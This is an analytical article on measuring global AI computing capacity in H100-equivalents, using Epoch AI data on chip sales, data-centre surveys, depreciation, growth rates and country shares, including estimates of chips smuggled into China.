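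The total depends heavily on the mix of chips. It would be 1.3 million H100e if all 1.9 gigawatts had powered H100s, and 2.3 million if they had all powered B200s. Starting from power reduces the influence of the deployment lag but doesn't remove it, because a longer lag means that OpenAI received fewer Blackwell chips before the end of the year. Epoch AI finds that uncertainty about the lag can lower its estimate by 17 per cent or raise it by 16 per cent.

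OpenAI also didn't specify whether it meant IT power or the power of whole sites. Epoch AI puts the probability that it meant IT power at 90 per cent, since technology companies usually quote that figure. If OpenAI meant whole sites, the estimate would fall to just over 1 million H100e.

Spending provides a separate check. OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI uses this figure and the going rental prices to calculate a total of 1.64 million H100e at the end of the year, close to the power-based figure. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimates are 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

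### Satellite images and permits

Most companies don't disclose their capacity, so Epoch AI surveys their data centres from the outside. The survey's *Methodology* lists three features that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse in a satellite image: large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Repeated images show when workers clear the land, put on the roofs and install the cooling.

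The cooling units also give a measure of size, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI counts the units, estimates the capacity of each from the number and width of its fans, and divides by an allowance for heat from other equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their combined cooling capacity is 210.5 megawatts according to the model. A permit for the building lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is equivalent to 211.7 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion.

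The match in Omaha is unusually good. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no visible external cooling, yet each can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

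Local permits can help estimate a data centre's power when images aren't enough. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, which lists the generators and their power. Owners often buy enough generators to cover the site's peak demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly have fewer than that. Epoch AI therefore compares several kinds of evidence where it can. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, estimates of each building's total power from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI chose 147.

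Neither the images nor the permits show the chips themselves. Cooling units indicate how much equipment a building can support, and an owner may install them before the racks arrive. If Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site contains, it infers them from what the owner had bought one quarter earlier. The estimated H100e at such a site therefore depend partly on the sales data and on an assumed lag. (Epoch AI also uses some site observations to estimate who owns which chips. It leaves those out when it works in the other direction, to avoid circular reasoning.)

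Outsiders can only partly check this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, while SemiAnalysis sells access to its own satellite-based model.

### What the survey covers

Epoch AI's survey grew from 86 sites in September 2026 to 99 by the end of November. The 99 sites had 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of total power, almost twice New York City's peak demand. The estimated share of the world's AI computing power covered by the survey rose only from 44 per cent to 46 per cent in early December, because the world total was also growing.

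The table shows the five sites with the most computing power at the end of November.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 | 1,139 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |

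New Carlisle has a quarter more electrical power than Abilene but a fifth less computing power. It uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which Epoch AI rates at about 750 H100e per megawatt, whereas Abilene's computing power per megawatt is close to that of Nvidia's Blackwell systems.

If the average site resembles these five, 15.7 gigawatts correspond to about 17 million H100e. Dividing by the 46 per cent coverage figure gives a world total of about 37 million in service. This mostly reproduces Epoch AI's own sales-based estimate, because Epoch AI obtained the 46 per cent by comparing its sites with that estimate. The 90 per cent interval for coverage runs from 30 to 79 per cent, which would put the total between 22 and 57 million. That range is too wide to show whether the deployment lag is one quarter or two.

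The gaps are also systematic. Most of the surveyed sites are in the United States, and Epoch AI mainly includes data centres that opened in 2024 or later. Many sites below 100 megawatts are missing, and together they could hold a lot of chips. The surveyed total also rises whenever Epoch AI discovers an existing site, so its growth partly reflects these discoveries rather than new construction.

### Capacity that arrives in stages

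Site observations are most useful for showing how much of an announced data centre exists. Owners usually announce the final size, but the buildings open one after another. In a June 2026 timeline, Epoch AI estimated Stargate Abilene's capacity at 130,000 H100e in September 2025, 250,000 in December and 510,000 in May 2026. It forecast 1 million by 1 November, which agrees with the later estimate in the table above.

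Other forecasts in the timeline turned out too high. Meta's Prometheus was supposed to have 1 million H100e by 1 October 2026, but Epoch AI's estimate at the end of November was 770,000. Counting the planned capacity as installed would have overstated Prometheus's capacity by 30 per cent. Estimates of current capacity also change quickly. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gave Colossus 2 an IT power of 946 megawatts and ranked it below New Carlisle. By the end of the month, the estimate was 1,246 megawatts and Colossus 2 ranked first.

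A site's capacity can also fall. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1, an older site, dropped from 280,000 H100e in July 2025 to 210,000 in September, then returned to 280,000 in November. Cumulative sales can only rise, so they would not show this dip.

### Failure, obsolescence and depreciation

Chips leave service because they fail or because they are no longer worth running. Depreciation changes only their value in the owner's accounts.

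Failures reduce the total only slightly while most chips are new. With threefold annual growth, losing a tenth of the chips every year lowers the total by about 5 per cent. At the end of 2025, that reduction would have been 1 million H100e, less than the effect of a one-month deployment lag.

When a chip becomes obsolete depends on what else the owner could do with the electricity. If electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, powering an H100 and its share of the site costs about 16 cents an hour. One-year rentals of H100s cost a little over $2 an hour in 2024. Once the owner has paid for the chip, running it is worthwhile even if the rent falls by three-quarters, as long as the site has power to spare.

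If power is scarce, an old chip can take up power that a better one could use. One megawatt of IT power supports 688 H100s or 478 B200s. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and a B200 for $4, and all of them are in use all year, replacing the H100s would raise the site's income by about $4.7 million a year. The B200s would cost $17.7 million at $37,000 each, so they would take almost four years to pay for themselves, even before the cost of new servers. If the rent of an H100 fell to $1 an hour, they would take only 20 months.

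Epoch AI's projections for Google's Omaha site suggest how strong this pressure could become. *Google Omaha* estimates the site's capacity at 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts in September 2026, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. If Google kept all its present chips there, the new ones would have to provide about 4,500 H100e per megawatt, nearly four times as much as Blackwell systems do. If Google replaced the old chips as well, the new ones would have to average about 2,300.

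A chip removed from one site remains part of the world's stock if its owner moves it to a building with spare power or sells it.

### A chip with no book value

The OECD manual *Measuring Capital* describes two totals for the same assets: the productive stock, which measures how much work they can do, and the wealth stock (or net stock), which measures their market value. Installed capacity measured in H100e is a productive stock.

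An accelerator behaves roughly like what economists call a "one-hoss shay", an asset that works at full strength until it stops. The name comes from a carriage in an 1858 poem by Oliver Wendell Holmes that ran perfectly for a hundred years and then fell apart all at once.

Company accounts contain a third number, the book value. It starts at the purchase price and usually falls to zero in equal annual amounts over the years the company expects to use the asset. The table uses the example of an H100 that cost $30,000 and works for seven years.

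| End of year | Computing power | Book value, six-year life | Book value, three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 H100e | $25,000 | $20,000 |
| 2 | 1 H100e | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 3 | 1 H100e | $15,000 | $0 |
| 4 | 1 H100e | $10,000 | $0 |
| 5 | 1 H100e | $5,000 | $0 |
| 6 | 1 H100e | $0 | $0 |
| 7 | 1 H100e | $0 | $0 |

After three years, the chip's book value is either half its price or zero, depending on the depreciation schedule its owner chose, but the chip can still do as much arithmetic as when it was new. Book value can also differ from market value. One owner could record a chip at $15,000 and another could record an identical chip at zero, even if both could sell them for $8,000.

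Under straight-line depreciation, the book value of a company's chips falls by 17 per cent in the first year on a six-year schedule, or 33 per cent on a three-year one. An analyst who used book value to track the company's computing power would see that decline even though the company still had every chip.

### The dispute over service lives

The large cloud companies assume fairly long lives. Their annual reports give the following periods for servers, a category that includes AI chips.

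| Company | Service life | Last change up to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 6 years | Up from 4 in 2023 |
| Microsoft | 6 years | Up from 4 in fiscal 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | Up from 5 in January 2025 |
| Amazon | 5 years for some servers, 6 for others | Some down from 6 to 5 in January 2025 |

Assuming that servers last longer raises reported profit without changing anything in the data centre. A company with $12 billion of new servers records $3 billion of depreciation a year if it spreads the cost over four years, and $2 billion if it spreads it over six. Meta expected that adding six months to the assumed life would cut its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its equipment because technology was changing faster, particularly in AI.

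In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the cloud companies of inflating their profits in this way. He argued that Nvidia's chips have a product cycle of two to three years, so companies that buy huge numbers of them should not be lengthening the assumed lives of their equipment. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

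Nvidia replied in a memo to financial analysts that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because of how long they last, and that A100s from 2020 were still in heavy use. Burry answered that a chip in use isn't necessarily profitable.

Both may be right, because they disagree mainly about value. If a cloud company pays $30,000 for a chip and competition from newer chips soon halves the rent it can charge, it may lose money on the purchase, and a shorter depreciation schedule would have been more accurate. The company would still keep the chip running as long as the rent covered electricity and upkeep. Burry's argument would hold for the company's accounts, but the chip would still count toward computing power.

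Rental prices so far in 2026 support longer estimates of chip lifetimes. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30 per cent that year, whereas rapid obsolescence would lower it. Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a site whose first 100,000 H100e began operating in September 2024, before Blackwell chips reached the market. But these prices reflect a shortage and could fall quickly if supply caught up. The H100's service record is also still short, since even the units sold in 2023 were only about three years old in 2026.

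### When retirements start to matter

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales estimates puts the typical life of an Nvidia chip at three to six years. The exact figure made little difference to the computing power in service at the end of 2025. The growth rates in the section on arithmetic imply that vendors had sold about 1.7 million H100e by the end of 2023. Even if all of those chips had left service, the total of 20 million would have fallen by less than 9 per cent.

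The future effect depends on how much computing power is sold each year after 2025. The table compares two assumptions about those sales, using the shortest chip life in Epoch AI's range, three years from the date of sale.

| End of year | Sold, if sales grow 2.2-fold a year | Share retired | Sold, if sales stay flat | Share retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 49 million | 4% | 33 million | 5% |
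| 2027 | 114 million | 6% | 47 million | 14% |
| 2028 | 256 million | 8% | 60 million | 33% |

If sales grow fast, an analyst can ignore retirements until 2028 and still be within a tenth of the correct figure. With flat sales, 20 million of the 60 million H100e sold by the end of 2028 would have retired. The 40 million still in service would be no more than at the end of 2027, even though cumulative sales would have risen by more than a quarter during 2028. With a six-year life, the large batches of 2024 and 2025 would retire in 2030 and 2031, which would delay the problem by three years.

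Retirements may also come in waves, because companies bought most chips of each generation within a few years. The Hopper chips that Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025 amount to about 4 million H100e. That was a fifth of all computing power sold by the end of that year, but would be only 8 per cent of the 49 million H100e in the table for 2026. In an older series that grew 2.3-fold a year, Epoch AI found that a generation of Nvidia chips usually falls below half of Nvidia's cumulative computing power about four years after its introduction. If owners run their chips for five or six years, most of a generation will retire after it has fallen below half of the total. If growth slows, the generation will still be a large part of the total when it retires.

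## Published growth rates compared

How soon retirements matter depends on how fast computing power grows, and published growth rates range from 2.3-fold to about sixfold a year. The rates in the table all come from Epoch AI, but they differ because they cover different quantities, vendors and years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | What grew | Vendors | Period | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
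| 2.3× | 10 months | Total computing power | Nvidia | Since 2019 | February 2025 |
| 3.3× | 7 months | Computing power sold per quarter | Nvidia; Google from November 2022; AMD, Amazon and Huawei from 2024 | 2022 to 2025 | January 2026 |
| about 3× | 8 months | Cumulative sales | All tracked vendors | 2025 | May 2026 |
| 2.7× | 8 months | Computing power added per year | All tracked vendors | 2025 against 2024 | May 2026 |
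| about 6× | 5 months | Computing power added per quarter | All tracked vendors | 2023 | October 2026 |
| about 2.5× | 9 months | Computing power added per quarter | All tracked vendors | Since 2024 | October 2026 |

The first rate is the only long-run figure for a total. Epoch AI's table of Nvidia chips starts in 2012, so the 2019 total already includes several years of sales, which avoids the exaggerated growth of a series that starts from zero.

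The table's figures for single years are less reliable. They imply that Nvidia added only 10 per cent more computing power in 2023 than in 2022, whereas the newer sales estimates show a fourfold increase. Nvidia's compute revenue rose 3.4-fold between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2024, so the newer estimates are much more plausible.

### The seven-month and nine-month headlines

On 9 January 2026, Epoch AI published a chart with the headline "Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months". The trend is based on the H100e sold in each quarter, which is a flow, although most readers would take the headline to mean the total, especially as the text below the chart refers to "total available computing capacity". Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the quarterly figures and converted the slope into growth by a factor of 3.3 a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1.

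The October headline says that "new" capacity is doubling every nine months, and Epoch AI's subtitle specifies that this means the computing power of chips sold each quarter. Both headlines therefore describe the same quantity. The new wording is more accurate, but it doesn't explain the longer doubling time.

Most of the difference between the January and October trends comes from the periods they cover. The January trend includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold, while the October trend starts in 2024. Readers can measure this effect by repeating the fit on the quarterly figures in the January 2026 table. The results below use only quarters with complete data, and all end with the third quarter of 2025.

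| Vendors | First quarter | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Q2 2022 | 3.9× | 6.1 months |
| Nvidia and Google | Q2 2022 | 3.6× | 6.6 months |
| Nvidia | Q2 2022 | 3.3× | 6.9 months |
| All five | Q1 2024 | 2.7× | 8.3 months |
| Nvidia | Q1 2024 | 2.7× | 8.3 months |

For all five vendors, starting in 2024 instead of 2022 lengthens the doubling time from 6.1 to 8.3 months without any new data. The remaining increase to nine months must come from data for later quarters and from revisions, such as the lower estimate for Amazon's Trainium2.

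The 3.9 in the first row is higher than the published 3.3 but within the published figure's interval. Treating the unfinished last quarter of 2025 as complete lowers the result to 3.4, which may explain the published figure. Epoch AI also revised its estimates later in January, after the 3.3 figure appeared, so the original data may have given a lower rate.

Growth in the total is probably slowing from 3 times in 2025 to 2.7 times in 2026. This assumes that additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026, in which case vendors will sell about 33 million H100e and the total will reach 53 million. Reading both headlines as statements about the total would overstate the slowdown, because growth would seem to fall from 3.3 to 2.5 times a year.

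Similar doubling times have been published for the largest individual AI supercomputers and data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a doubling time of nine months for the performance of the leading AI supercomputers. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record was 100,000 H100e in September 2024, when Colossus 1 opened, and Colossus 2 had 1,475,000 at the end of November 2026, which fits that pace. But a record can rise just because one company puts more of its chips in one place, so it is weak evidence about the world total.

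### The effect of adding vendors

Data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei start only in 2024. Including them in the fits above raises the growth rate from 3.6 to 3.9 and shortens the doubling time by about two weeks. This effect is small compared with that of the starting date, but larger than the "minimal" effect Epoch AI expected. If the three vendors' sales had grown before 2024 at the same pace as Nvidia's and Google's combined, the rate for a complete series would be close to 3.6.

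Google also enters the data late, with its first sales in November 2022, which accounts for part of the gap between the growth rates of 3.3 for Nvidia alone and 3.6 for the two together. Most of the gap is probably real, though. Between the second quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, well within the period with data for both companies, the computing power sold each quarter grew 24-fold for Google's TPUs and 11-fold for Nvidia.

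Fits that start in 2024 avoid the problem because all five vendors are present throughout. They give 2.7 with or without Nvidia's competitors.

### Checking the 2025 figures against each other

The two rates for 2025 come from the same Epoch AI article, and they imply a third rate, for 2024.

1. The total tripled to 20 million H100e, so it was 6.7 million at the start of the year and vendors added 13.3 million.
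2. Those additions were 2.7 times the previous year's, so vendors added 4.9 million in 2024.
3. The total at the end of 2023 was therefore about 1.7 million.
4. It grew from 1.7 million to 6.7 million in 2024, or 3.9-fold.

The January table gives similar amounts, with 1.6 million sold by the end of 2023 and 5.3 million added in 2024. These figures confirm that the total grew faster in 2024 than in 2025.

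The estimate that the total grew 3.9-fold in 2024 is much less certain than the rates used to calculate it. If "tripled" means growth of between 2.9-fold and 3.1-fold, the total grew between 3.4-fold and 4.5-fold. An error of 3 per cent in that rate becomes an error of about 15 per cent in the estimate, because the total for the end of 2023 is calculated as a small difference between large numbers.

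Comparing whole years also gives different results from comparing quarters. Nvidia's sales of computing power in 2023 were 4.1 times those of 2022, but its sales in the last quarter of 2023 were 5.8 times those of a year earlier. The whole-year figure understates the surge because sales were still low in early 2023. For 2024, the whole-year figure was the higher one, at 3.0 times compared with 2.8 for the last quarter. The growth factor of 2.7 for additions in 2025 compares whole years, while the factor of 2.5 since 2024 is a trend in quarterly sales, so the two could differ slightly even with identical data.

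### How 70 per cent more spending tripled the total

Capital expenditure grew by only about 70 per cent in 2025, so the 2.7-fold growth in additions would have required each dollar to buy almost 60 per cent more computing power. More detailed price data show an increase of that size.

Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what customers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar rose by an average of 49 per cent a year, but until mid-2024 it rose by only 6 per cent a year. It then roughly doubled each year as customers moved to Blackwell chips. Chips bought in 2025 provided 91 per cent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024.

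Epoch AI calculated that 91 per cent figure using total processing performance (TPP) rather than H100e. TPP multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. Most chips double their speed when the numbers are half as wide, so their TPP is the same at either width. The B300 is an exception, because its 4-bit rate is three times its 8-bit rate. It has about 1.5 times the TPP of a B200, although the two chips have the same rating in H100e.

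The table corrects for this by counting each B300 at its 8-bit rating. Spending is in constant 2025 dollars.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | $120 billion | $196 billion | 1.63× |
| H100e per $1 billion | 42,000 | 70,000 | 1.68× |
| Computing power added (H100e) | 5.0 million | 13.7 million | 2.7× |

Spending on chips rose by 63 per cent after inflation, or about 67 per cent before it, close to the growth in capital expenditure. Combined with the 68 per cent improvement in computing power per dollar, the inflation-adjusted rise gives the 2.7-fold growth in additions. Spending and chip prices are therefore enough to explain the growth, but the match does not independently test the sales estimates, because both calculations rely on them.

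Some of the improvement in computing power per dollar comes from in-house chips, which Epoch AI values at the low prices that Google and Amazon pay their suppliers. In 2025, Google's v6e chip made up less than 5 per cent of spending but 15 per cent of the computing power added. Without it, the improvement would have been 55 per cent instead of 68.

The last step from 70 per cent to a tripling depends on the starting total. The world began 2025 with 6.7 million H100e, only about 1.4 times what vendors had sold during 2024. Purchases in 2025 added 13.3 million, twice the starting total, so the total tripled. If the world had started the year with 10 million, the same purchases would have increased the total only 2.3-fold.

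Epoch AI's rough forecast is that chips will become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, but few recent years have been close to that average. If spending grows by 70 per cent, additions to capacity grow 1.8-fold in a year when performance per dollar improves by 6 per cent, and 3.4-fold in a year when it doubles.

Epoch AI reported in October that growth in additions may have slowed further since 2024, but that the evidence was not statistically significant and the apparent slowdown might reflect a lull between chip generations. Re-rated as above, the computing power sold in the first three quarters of 2025 was 3.2, 2.9 and 2.9 times its level a year earlier, but in the fourth quarter it was only 2.3 times as high.

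Nvidia sold its first Blackwell chips in late 2024, so only the last comparison has Blackwell sales in both years. The earlier comparisons include the full one-time gain from moving from Hopper to Blackwell. Spending growth also slowed, from 87 per cent in the first quarter to 56 per cent in the fourth, so the change of chip generation does not fully explain the slowdown. The October estimate ends before the first Rubin sales, which should show whether growth recovers.

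### Limits of the H100-equivalent

The choice of unit can change a growth rate as much as the choice of period. The computing power added in 2025 was 2.7 times that added in 2024 when measured in H100e, but 3.1 times when measured in TPP. The whole difference comes from the B300's 4-bit speed. The B300 was able to shift the total because it accounted for more than half of all chip spending in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI notes that the choice between such units doesn't matter in most cases, which is true for most other chips.

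Which rate to use depends on the purpose. The extra 4-bit speed is very useful, but only to companies that run their models in 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI chose the 8-bit rate because AI companies now widely use 8-bit numbers to train and run models.

The H100e also does not count memory, which affects the H200 as well as the B300. Customers who switched from the H100 to the H200 in 2024 went from 80 to 141 gigabytes of memory per chip, which gave them more capacity for running large models but no more H100e. The sales estimates can't be corrected for this because Nvidia never disclosed how its sales divided between the two chips.

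A chip's arithmetic rating varies with the product it comes in. According to Epoch AI, a B200 or B300 is rated about 10 per cent higher in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems than on its own. Epoch AI applies the higher rating to all B200s and B300s because customers buy most Blackwell chips in such systems. If a fifth of the chips were standalone, this would overstate Blackwell's total computing power by about 2 per cent.

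The performance users get depends on much more than the chip's rating. Epoch AI lists software, model design, the type of work, rack and network layout, and memory speed as other factors. Improvements in any of these can raise the output of existing chips with no change in H100e. A poor match between chip and task can reduce output.

### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, introduced in November 2026, accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Inference means running a finished model, here as an agent that carries out long tasks in many steps. While the agent works, the chip stores data in its memory about a long text that includes the agent's instructions, the files it has read and the results of earlier steps.

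A simplified example shows why links between chips matter as well as memory. Suppose a model occupies 600 gigabytes and each request needs another 10 gigabytes for its text.

1. A server with eight H200s divides the model into eight parts, so each chip holds 75 gigabytes of it. That leaves 66 of the chip's 141 gigabytes, enough for about 6 requests.
2. A rack with 72 B300s divides the model into 72 parts of about 8 gigabytes each. That leaves 280 of each chip's 288 gigabytes, enough for about 28 requests.

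A B300 in the rack can hold more than four times as many requests as an H200, although it has only twice as much memory. This advantage depends on fast links, because the chips must exchange data for every word the model writes. Memory speed is also a limit, because the chip must reread the stored text for each new word. A chip with large but slow memory could hold many requests and still serve them too slowly to be useful.

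A B300 scores eight times as high as an H200 on the index but only about 2.5 times as high in H100e, so the index rises much faster than the H100e total when customers replace Hopper chips with Blackwell chips.

On 18 November, Epoch AI reported that agentic inference capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing capacity. Both figures most likely describe cumulative sales, which approximate a stock. The 2.6-fold figure is consistent with this, since cumulative sales were about 12 million H100e in mid-2025 and would reach 31 million by mid-2026 at that rate. A projection from 20 million at the end of 2025, with quarterly sales starting at 4 million and growing 2.5-fold a year, gives the same total. But 2.6-fold annual growth would be almost as plausible for quarterly sales, so this check alone is not conclusive.

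Blackwell's share is better evidence. A Russian-language article on the index puts Blackwell at 50 per cent of 8-bit capacity in mid-2026. In the January table, Blackwell chips made up 27 per cent of everything sold by mid-2025 and 54 per cent of what vendors sold in that quarter. Over the next year, Nvidia sold almost only Blackwell chips. Blackwell's share of the total could therefore be expected to rise from 27 to 50 per cent, but a fall in its share of quarterly sales from 54 to 50 per cent would be surprising.

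If both figures are totals, the chips sold during the year provide on average 2.25 times as much inference capacity per H100e as the chips sold before. Vendors added 3.6 times the starting capacity by the index and 1.6 times the starting capacity in H100e, and 3.6 divided by 1.6 is 2.25. These figures include chips that owners had yet to install, so the number of agents that companies could run may have grown at a different rate.

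The faster growth is in the kind of capacity most likely to run short. Epoch AI concluded in an earlier analysis that a shortage of computing power was probably near if current trends continued, particularly for agents that work with long texts. Growth of 4.6 times a year would ease such a shortage more than one would expect from the H100e figures, if demand grows more slowly than that.

The index depends on the task it models. Requests with short texts take up little memory, so the B300's extra memory helps less, and capacity for answering brief questions has probably grown by less than 4.6 times. For training, the 2.6-fold growth in H100e is still the better measure.

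## Shares by country, owner and user

Shares depend on the measure as much as growth rates do. A vendor's share can be its share of all computing power sold to date, of computing power sold this year, or of revenue. Shares by country or company also depend on how chips are assigned, because a chip may be located in one country, owned by a company from another and used by a customer in a third.

### Nvidia's share of computing power and of money

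By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 13 million of the world's 20 million H100e, or 65 per cent. Its share of recent additions was probably a little higher. In the six months to late January 2026, Nvidia earned about $114 billion from data-centre products, of which roughly $92 billion came from products other than networking and software. At $16,500 per H100e, which is between the prices of the B200 and the B300, $92 billion buys about 5.5 million H100e. That is just under 70 per cent of the roughly 8 million that all vendors sold in the second half of 2025.

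| Measure | Nvidia | All vendors | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sales, end of 2025 | 13 million H100e | 20 million H100e | 65% |
| Additions, second half of 2025 | about 5.5 million H100e | about 8 million H100e | about 70% |
| Spending on chips, 2025 | about $157 billion | $196 billion | 80% |

Nvidia's share of the money is larger because its chips cost more per H100e. If a vendor receives a share d of the money and supplies a share s of the computing power, its price compared with the other vendors' average is

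relative price = [d ÷ (1 − d)] ÷ [s ÷ (1 − s)]

Nvidia earned 80 per cent of the revenue and supplied 65 to 70 per cent of the computing power, so it charged about twice as much per H100e as its competitors.

Google's TPUs made up a larger share of the computing power shipped than of revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That was about a quarter of the computing power added worldwide in those three months, if additions had kept growing 2.5-fold a year. At UBS's expected prices, the TPUs cost $8 billion to $12 billion, while Nvidia's compute revenue over roughly the same months was about $86 billion. TPUs therefore accounted for at most 12 per cent of revenue.

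### Five figures for China

Huawei made an estimated 530,000 H100e in 2025, about 4 per cent of the 13.3 million that vendors sold worldwide. That figure covers only one vendor and one year. Estimates of China's share of total installed capacity are higher, and they vary with what they include.

| Measure | Date | China's share | Smuggled chips | Chips rented abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's part of worldwide additions | 2025 | 4% | No | No |
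| Chips that Chinese companies own | End of 2025 | Just over 5% | No | No |
| Legal, domestic and smuggled chips | End of 2025 | About 9% | Yes | No |
| Chips that ended up in China, from customs records | 2022 to 2026 | About 10% | In part | No |
| Computing power that Chinese companies can use | Spring 2026 | About 14% | Yes | Yes |

The ownership figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Adding a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e raises China's share to about 9 per cent. The world total stays the same because Nvidia had already recorded those chips as sales to customers elsewhere.

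The last row comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It adds up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and computing power rented abroad to estimate a total of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. More than a third of the total was rented.

A colleague at ChinaTalk reached almost the same total by estimating demand, but the agreement is weak evidence. He estimated that China's AI workloads needed at least 558,000 H100e, then assumed that only 20 per cent of the whole fleet was in use. His plausible range of 10 to 30 per cent would give a total between 1.9 and 5.6 million H100e. The 558,000 figure already allows for some idle time, so the calculation may count some of that time twice.

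Huawei's share of AI computing power is much larger in China than worldwide because Nvidia, its main competitor, can hardly sell in China. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power. Worldwide, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

The two numbers in a share should also be from the same date. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the computing power available to China in 2026 at 4.6 million H100e, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. That is 23 per cent of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, but only 15 per cent of the roughly 31 million sold by mid-2026.

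### Customs records

When a server crosses a border, customs offices on both sides normally record its category, its value and the other country. In principle, analysts can use these records to calculate how much hardware stayed in each country:

hardware added = imports − exports + domestic production for home use

Domestic production matters most for China, because customs data don't include Huawei chips that go straight to Chinese data centres. Epoch AI combines customs and production data to estimate that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

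Customs categories alone are too broad to separate AI servers from ordinary ones. Tom's Hardware, reporting on Taiwan's exports to Malaysia, could identify only shipments of "computer systems" and of components that "may include" AI accelerators. The records also give values in dollars, so analysts need to know which chips a shipment contained before they can convert its value into H100e.

Trade data are most useful alongside evidence about installed chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) published monthly AI-related imports next to the computing power of known AI clusters. It treated the Chinese cluster figures as a lower bound, because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little.

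Three similar figures for the United States measure different things. The 72 per cent is based on where chips ended up. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of known AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. Five American companies own about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but some of their chips are in other countries.

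Differences between two countries' trade records can reveal hidden trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Smugglers have to deceive the authorities that enforce export controls, but the chips are legal to sell in China, so buyers have less reason to hide them on arrival.

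The sixfold gap doesn't prove smuggling. Import values usually include freight and insurance, but freight could explain only a small part of the gap. Indirect routes could explain more, because a country may list goods by where they were made even if they arrived through a third country.

Malaysia's trade minister said in an interview that American officials had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, Fortune (2025) reported. He said Washington wanted to make sure that servers containing the chips reached their stated destination.

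### Estimates of smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two calculations to estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

1. **Diversion.** Indictments and news reports describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equal to 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduces this for allegations that may be false or overstated, then increases it for cases that nobody has detected. The median result is 530,000 H100e.
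2. **Resale.** Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, with between about 200 and 12,000 chips each. It then adds chips that bypass these sellers. The median for both years is 700,000 H100e.

Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of diverted chips investigators have found. If they found 80 per cent, the true number would be 1.25 times the number found, but if they found 10 per cent, it would be ten times the number found. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged computing power. In the larger one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware. Courts have not yet tested many of the allegations.

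The other case compares a flow (chips imported) with a stock (chips on site). Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 could have gone to China, although the difference between the two figures isn't enough to show where they went.

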